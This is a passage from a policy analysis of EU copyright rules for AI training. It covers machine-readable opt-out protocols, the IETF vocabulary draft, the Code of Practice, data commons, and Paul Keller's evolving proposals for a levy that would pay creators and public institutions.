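The scope of the opt-out matters just as much, because TDM includes far more than AI training. A Hungarian appeal court has treated scraping and indexing as TDM, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). A full TDM opt-out might therefore also keep a work out of search engines, unless another exception applies. In 2024 Keller suggested two options, "no-tdm" and "no-generative-ai". His 2025 paper for Open Future, *A vocabulary for opting out of AI training*, has three nested categories, from broadest to narrowest: all TDM, AI training, and generative AI training.

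Suppose a photographer wants search engines to show her pictures but refuses all AI training. A full TDM opt-out is too broad for her, but opting out of only generative AI would still let a developer use her bird photographs to train a model that only identifies species. She needs the middle category, which covers all AI training but not search. Robots.txt has had no general way to express it, so she has to list crawlers by name. The Japanese guide *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (AI観測ラボ, 2026) explains that she can block GPTBot, which OpenAI uses for training, and admit OAI-SearchBot, which it uses for search. She must then do the same for every other company and watch for new crawlers.

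If a travel blog copies one of her pictures and the blog's robots.txt allows everything, a crawler can collect the picture there without reading her rules. A C2PA note travels with the file, but the blog's software may remove it during upload. An ISCC entry would still work, because the developer could calculate the code from the picture and look it up. That requires a funded registry that checks who owns each work. Keller suggested that the Commission, a non-profit or several linked organisations could run one. None of these three arrangements exists at scale yet.

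In his UK response, Keller wrote that an opt-out should remove "all instances of the opted-out work" from the training data. That would include a copy on a travel blog, and robots.txt can't ensure that every copy is removed.

### The dispute over a common vocabulary

Keller has taken the vocabulary to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Its AI Preferences group began work in early 2025. He co-edits the group's draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026). Version 08, from September 2026, is still a draft, but the group intends it to become a standard. Editors write down what a group agrees on, so the draft isn't a statement of Keller's own views.

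The group has moved away from his three nested categories and now distinguishes AI training, search and the use of content in AI answers. Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the group has nearly settled its definition of training and has provisionally agreed most of its definition of search. It is still arguing about AI answers, the category that would cover a chatbot fetching a news article, as in Like Company. Noble objects to the project on other grounds, accusing some companies of trying to write their business models into internet standards.

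On 30 October 2026, without waiting for the group, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would honour a new robots.txt signal proposed by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* puts a general term for a purpose, such as AI training, in the line where a site would normally name a crawler. A few lines would then replace the photographer's long list. Keller had proposed nearly the same thing in 2024, using generic crawler names such as "*-genai".

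The signal has no official status at the IETF, but Cooper thinks it could become the standard in practice, since all four companies have promised to support it by 2027. It has no equivalent for search, and companies may apply it differently. OpenAI says in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* (2026) that it covers "foundational generative AI training". Rijo reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026) that at Google it will also cover the live retrieval behind Gemini's answers. Because it is a location signal, it does not apply to the picture on the travel blog.

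### The Code of Practice and the missing list

In 2023 Keller and Warso asked the Commission to name the opt-out protocols that developers should respect. They warned that if opt-outs failed in practice, the EU would probably reopen copyright law. By 2025 Keller also wanted developers to comply with every standardised protocol and to publish which crawlers they use and which opt-outs they honour.

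The July 2025 Code of Practice includes part of what Keller wants. Under Measure 1.3 of its copyright chapter, companies that sign must use crawlers that obey robots.txt. They must publish information about their crawlers and opt-out measures, and let rightholders receive automatic updates. They must also respect other machine-readable protocols, including ones attached to works, but only if a standards organisation has adopted them or if they are technically workable, widely used and generally agreed in EU-level talks. The commitment covers crawling by the company or on its behalf. The Code leaves data scraped independently by third parties to copyright law.

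So a signatory must obey the photographer's robots.txt now, but her C2PA note counts under the Code only once it meets one of those conditions. The Commission opened a survey in December 2025 to find protocols that qualify. Keller responded on 21 January 2026 and found a flaw in every protocol he assessed.

| Protocol | Attached to | Keller's assessment | Uptake he had seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDMRep | Location | Refers explicitly to Article 4(3), but barely distinguishes between uses | Limited, mainly news publishers close to its development |
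| C2PA assertions | Work | Mature and precise, but easy to strip and unsuited to changing web pages | Limited |
| ai.txt | Location | Apparently no longer maintained | Very limited |
| Do Not Train registry (Spawning) | Both | Apparently no longer maintained, and closed to the public | Substantial at first |
| TDM.ai | Work | Strong design based on ISCC codes, but immature and dependent on a registry | None yet |

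De Champris agrees about several of these faults, in particular that websites routinely strip metadata. But he wants the Commission to leave the work to the IETF, whereas Keller has long wanted the Commission to lead until a robust standard exists. De Champris also complained that the Commission had shut technology trade associations out of its workshops. Individual developers could still take part, because the Commission had promised to invite every provider that signed the Code. The first workshop, in June 2026, ended in disagreement, and the Commission postponed the second, which was supposed to produce the agreed list.

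## Data commons and collective payment for AI training

Much of what people put online has no opt-out, so companies may train on it without paying. Keller wants this material to stay available, but he thinks companies that earn money from it should contribute something in return. The idea grew out of doubts about openness that he and Tarkowski had before ChatGPT existed.

### The Paradox of Open

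Keller and Tarkowski launched Open Future in 2021 with *The Paradox of Open*, an essay about what had gone wrong in their own movement. They argued that a few companies now control so much of the flow of information that openness helps to concentrate power as well as to challenge it. In *Beyond the fetish of open*, a reply published by Open Future, Balázs Bodó described how the dominant platforms could turn free resources into knowledge, power and capital without contributing anything back.

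The legal scholar James Boyle was less convinced. In Open Future's *Misunderestimating openness*, he imagined a movement that gives up on free speech because the rich have the loudest voices, and campaigns for "free-ish" speech instead. His warning is fair, because a condition that keeps a large company from using an open resource will usually hinder other people too. Keller and Tarkowski restated their thesis in Open Future's *Paradox of Open Redux* (2023) and acknowledged that open activists disagreed about whether and how to address power imbalances.

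Five months later, in Open Future's *AI, the Commons, and the limits of copyright* (2023), Keller called AI training a case of the paradox because open access to the digital commons had made generative models possible, and a handful of companies were turning the commons into proprietary products. He proposed a levy on commercial deployment. This partly avoids Boyle's objection, because everyone can still use the material and only those who make money from it pay.

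### What a data commons adds to an open licence

An open licence gives everyone the same permission in advance and doesn't require anyone to look after the material afterwards. A data commons is a shared collection that a community or public body governs by deciding what goes in, checking its quality and setting the terms of access. Open Future's *Commons Based Data Set Governance for AI* (2024) gives practical reasons for this governance. In a badly curated data set, test questions can leak into the training data and make a model look better than it is, and the model may pick up unintended biases. Tarkowski's *A data pathway to building public AI* adds a political reason, to stop dominant companies from extracting the value. Keller's *Publishing cultural heritage data in the age of AI* outlines a framework for conditional access for museums, libraries and archives, but only as a starting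 point for discussion.

Getting access to books for AI training can be hard. A Slovenian team building GAMS, a family of small language models, needs good Slovene text, which is scarce online. The National Library first gave the team works that copyright doesn't cover. Access to its protected books took two years to negotiate. An agreement reached in June 2026 made the library's digitised collection available for developing language models, according to Drabczyk and Tarkowski's *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (2026). The agreement rests on copyright law and on legal deposit, publishers' duty to give the library copies of what they publish. For protected material, the team relies on the research exception in Article 3.

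The library can therefore give one project access to its texts, but it's much less clear that the project can share them with anyone else. One developer Drabczyk and Tarkowski interviewed had hoped that the right to keep copies for verification would also let a team share its training data so that others could replicate the work, but lawyers called the clause too weak. A team in Warsaw may have to negotiate separately with its own library.

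Drabczyk, of the Polish foundation Centrum Cyfrowe, and Tarkowski therefore recommend a European public training corpus and a legal right to share data for research. Maja Bogataj Jančič contributed to the study. Keller did not co-write it, so the corpus is his colleagues' proposal. They argue that the Slovenian agreement shows such a corpus is possible. That seems optimistic, since an agreement in one small country does not show that 27 countries could pool their libraries.

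The study also complicates one of Keller's arguments. He wants Europe to build public AI, which Tarkowski and Felix Sieker define in *European Public AI Policy Brief* by its transparent governance, public accountability, fair access to components and public purpose. In Open Future's *Leveraging Article 3 of the CDSM Directive to build public AI models*, Keller argued that Article 3 puts universities and libraries in a uniquely good position to build it. Some developers of such models, however, consider Article 3 too risky to rely on. The Polish consortium PLLUM consists entirely of research institutions, but it chose Article 4, which allows opt-outs, because companies would also use the finished model. The German project SOOFI started under Article 3 and switched for the same reason. Eight interviews can't settle what Article 3 permits, but they show that it is of little use if lawyers advise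 against relying on it.

### Why Keller thinks licensing is not enough

Keller developed much of his case for payment in response to Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who had helped shape the CDSM Directive. In July 2025 Voss published a draft report on copyright and generative AI, and Parliament adopted a revised version on 10 March 2026. As an own-initiative report, it makes recommendations to the Commission but has no legal force.

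In Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025), Keller pointed out that the draft argued that Article 4 doesn't cover AI training, then proposed an exception with nearly the same structure. But he agreed with Voss that creators needed to be paid and that a licensing market was unlikely to achieve that. The adopted text accepts that the mining exceptions cover training. It relies on voluntary collective licensing, which it recommends about four times by Keller's count.

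In Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026), Keller replied that nothing stops rightholders from offering collective licences today. Developers have little reason to buy them, because training on public content carries little legal risk. The evidence so far supports him. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, a two-part legal analysis, cites just over 79 individual deals worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025. It also cites an EU survey that found that collective licences for AI training were rare. PLLUM needed a dedicated team to negotiate with publishers, and the texts it obtained made up only a small part of its data.

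But the legal risk is low largely because of Article 4, which Keller has spent years defending. If developers needed permission, they would have a strong reason to buy licences from publishers and record labels, so part of the market failure he describes comes from the law he prefers. His argument is stronger for the enormous number of works that nobody manages, because no change in the law would produce a seller for them.

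Keller also argues that payment should fall due when a company sells something. During training, nobody knows what a model will earn or how much any one work contributes to it. That uncertainty is a weak reason on its own, since developers also buy chips and electricity before they know what a model will earn. A better reason is that a charge at the training stage would also apply to universities and volunteer groups, which may never earn anything. According to Wolters Kluwer, the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben similarly warns that upfront payment puts costs at the wrong stage.

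Copyright payments would also miss some contributors. In a 2026 essay for Bot Populi, Keller describes the most substantial part of the commons as public domain works, open access research, digitised library collections and things people shared with no thought of payment. Drabczyk and Tarkowski describe the usual web-crawl data sets as largely protected material, with a small portion that is openly licensed or out of copyright. Both descriptions can be true, because a forum post is protected by copyright even if its writer has never heard of a collective management organisation. This means that most of the people Keller has in mind do hold rights but have no practical way to collect money for them.

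### Would a levy make disclosure less important?

Voss's draft required full documentation of sources, even for pages that a chatbot retrieves while answering a question. Developers who failed to provide it would face an "irrebuttable presumption" that they had trained on protected works. Keller thought that reporting every such retrieval would overwhelm rightholders with useless data. A levy could be based on an assumption of mass use, so a company would owe money without anyone having to prove that it had copied a particular novel.

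That works for collecting the money, but to divide it, a collective management organisation has to decide how much the novelist gets. Without itemised records, it would need a substitute such as book sales or library loans. A company that had trained only on licensed data would also have to prove this to avoid the levy. Keller limited the claim to copyright, so people who want to know whether a model contains their personal data would still need the training-data summary.

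### Three versions of the levy

Keller's 2023 proposal lacked detail. He doubted that national laws could handle the problem and looked to a United Nations agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The money might support the digital commons or even a climate adaptation fund. Creators would keep their opt-outs. He developed the levy in a white paper, *Beyond AI and copyright* (Keller, 2025), and then in the Bot Populi essay. He turned it into a more detailed mechanism in Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training*, published on 10 November 2026.

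| | White paper, June 2025 | Bot Populi essay, 2026 | Mechanism, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Revenue from services based on models trained on publicly available information | Commercial deployment of AI services | Commercial supply of access to such models on the EU market |
| Payer | Companies with commercial AI systems | Companies that deploy AI services commercially | Companies that supply model access, wherever they are based or trained the model |
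| Recipients | Creators, rightholders, public service media, heritage institutions, open content platforms and public AI | Institutions that sustain public information, including public AI | Mostly creators and rightholders; a fixed share for heritage institutions, open knowledge projects and public service media |
| Open models | Levy targets commercial systems | Development exempt | Development and release exempt; commercial supply is not |
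| Opt-outs | Keller still endorsed Article 4 two weeks later | No explicit change; control over live retrieval through access | End for training on publicly available content |

The November version returns in large part to copyright. It gives creators and rightholders an unwaivable statutory claim to payment that only collective management organisations can collect. In 2023 Keller warned that copyright licensing would unfairly favour the professionals who belong to such organisations. In the Bot Populi essay he criticised an Indian government working paper for sending all the money to registered rightholders through the same channel. His new fund would send most of the money that way too, but unlike the Indian plan it would reserve a fixed share for libraries, Wikipedia-like projects and broadcasters.

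Keller's essay made public AI funding one of three conditions for any levy, and he wrote that a mechanism failing any of them would either entrench inequality or miss the structural problem. The November fund falls short of that standard because neither of its two destinations is public AI. A national library could perhaps spend its share on building a model, but nothing in the outline requires it.

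The biggest change concerns opt-outs. In January 2026 Keller was still assessing opt-out protocols for the Commission. Ten months later he proposed that rightholders should no longer be able to opt publicly available content out of training. Content behind a paywall or other access control would stay outside the scheme, and developers would need a licence for it.

Open Future consulted AI developers on the proposal, including Mistral, the French company that had called for a levy earlier in the year, and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models. Open Future states that the proposal is its own. Mistral and Black Forest Labs would have to pay, but they could stop checking millions of websites for opt-outs, and their American and Chinese competitors would owe the same percentage on sales in Europe.

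### Following the money

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a company earns €400 million a year from selling model access in the EU. At a rate of 5 percent, the bottom of the 5–7 percent range in Voss's draft, it pays €20 million into the fund. If 70 percent goes to creators and rightholders, collective management organisations receive €14 million and the stewards of public content receive €6 million. If authors and performers are guaranteed half of the €14 million, they get €7 million, or €10 each if 700,000 people share it equally.

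Ten such companies would bring it to €100, which is welcome but won't replace a lost commission. The institutional share looks more useful. One company's payment would equal almost half of the €12.5 million that the EU offered for a three-year project on AI data, including a European web data service (ERA Portal Austria, 2026).

The choice of revenue matters as much as the rate. Voss's draft would have charged global revenue. If the same company earned €4 billion worldwide, 5 percent of that would be €200 million, ten times as much. Keller asked whose revenue the draft meant and from what activity. His own version counts only EU revenue from model access. But a search engine that adds AI answers to its results page may never sell model access separately, so someone has to put a price on that access. Keller lists this "deemed model access" among the open questions, along with the size of the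 shares.

Someone also has to set the payments. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe proposes independent valuation for fair remuneration where access to data isn't possible, and compulsory final-offer arbitration, in which each side names a figure and the arbitrator picks one of them. Final-offer arbitration discourages absurd demands, but it needs two parties, and a fund that serves novelists, archives and broadcasters has many more.

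### The loss of consent

The photographer from the previous section wants search engines to show her pictures but refuses AI training. Under the November mechanism, her robots.txt file would no longer keep her pictures out of training, so she would have to put them behind a login, where search engines probably couldn't show them either. The change would barely affect a newspaper that already has a paywall. Keller argues that rightholders keep control by restricting access, but this works better for those with subscribers than for those who need new people to find their work.

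The change also weakens Keller's answer to the three-step test, because without the opt-out he would have to rely on the payment alone. Senftleben thinks fair payment can prevent unreasonable prejudice to rightholders, but according to Wolters Kluwer, he assumes that opt-outs survive. Wolters Kluwer also warns that leaving rightholders no power to refuse may be disproportionate, however much they are paid. Szpunar's opinion helps Keller less here than it did with Article 4, because it concerns an exception that includes an opt-out.

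Developers wouldn't get complete certainty either. The levy would cover training, but a company whose chatbot reproduced song lyrics could presumably still face a claim like GEMA's.

### Will authors see the money?

Authors often sign their rights over to a publisher, label or studio. Elena Izyumenko of the University of Amsterdam argued in October 2026 that payments made in creators' names may therefore leave them with little or nothing, as reported in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026). The European Copyright Society (2025) had already observed publishers, producers and collective management organisations competing to use new types of contract to get training rights from authors.

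Keller's mechanism responds to this because authors cannot waive the claim, so they cannot be pressured into signing it away, and the guaranteed share stops intermediaries from taking everything. How well the guarantee works depends on the size of the share, which nobody has set. If it were 10 percent of the €14 million in the example, authors and performers could end up with €1.4 million while publishers and labels took the rest.

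### When does an open model become commercial?

If the Rotterdam company releases its weights for free, it owes nothing. If a Berlin firm then hosts the model and sells access for €10 million a year, the Berlin firm owes €500,000 at 5 percent. That seems reasonable, since whoever earns the revenue pays.

Other cases are harder. A consultant might install the free model on a client's computers and charge only for the installation. A bank might run it internally and sell nothing. A large company might give away its weights and earn money from the cloud services that run the model best. Keller acknowledges that the line for open models remains unsettled. The wording also covers developers he would probably like to exempt. The French company Pleias trains only on openly licensed texts, but those texts are also publicly available, so it would seem to owe the levy as soon as it sold access.

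Keller's promise of legal certainty to open-source developers also has an awkward consequence for authors, because it suggests that these developers too could ignore opt-outs. If so, they could train on the photographer's pictures without her permission, and she would receive no payment unless somebody later sold access to the model.

### Rival ways to pay

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has proposed a simpler scheme, a revenue-based levy on every company that markets or operates AI models commercially in Europe, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. The money would go to a European fund for new content and the cultural sector, and developers would be protected from liability for training on material accessible online. Individual creators would have no claim to payment. Keller's November mechanism offers developers similar terms but is considerably better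 for authors.

Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), an outline for the Commission consultation that Keller was also answering, is closer to his earlier position. It proposes a levy for an open information fund, explicitly without a remuneration right, and an EU registry of opt-outs. Germany would also keep opt-outs. Its position paper of 27 November proposes payment when AI output competes directly with human work, according to Mills's *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (2026). Rightholders who refuse could negotiate their own licences. But regulators would have to decide what counts as direct competition, which sounds at least as difficult as defining model access.

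Another option is extended collective licensing, in which an organisation negotiates a licence that also covers non-members unless they opt out. Spain published a draft decree for such a scheme in November 2024 but withdrew it two months later after authors' organisations objected, according to Wolters Kluwer. A national scheme can't override Article 4, so it could cover only works whose owners had already opted out of mining.

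The best economic support for Keller's change of mind is Peukert (2025), *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee. It modelled four policies and found that statutory licensing, in which the law permits use and an authority sets the price, did best under most assumptions. An unpaid exception with opt-outs, roughly the law today, came last because it shrinks the supply of existing data and pays nobody to create more. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta funded, instead regards opt-outs as a balanced approach and argues that copyright can also protect creators at the output stage.

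Peukert's reasoning doesn't support every part of Keller's plan. Peukert wants to pay for a continuing flow of new works, which is a weaker reason to fund archives that look after old ones. He also expects users to bear most of the cost, although Keller wants to charge AI companies. If a company passed on the whole 5 percent, a €20 monthly subscription would rise by about a euro.

Parliament paid for this analysis but took the opposite position in the text it adopted in March 2026, which opposes giving AI providers a global licence to train in return for a flat-rate payment. At the time, Keller described that passage as a significant change from the draft. Eight months later, he proposed something very close to the arrangement Parliament had opposed. The Commission will have both Parliament's text and Keller's proposal available as it prepares draft legislation, which Mills expects in the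 first half of 2027.
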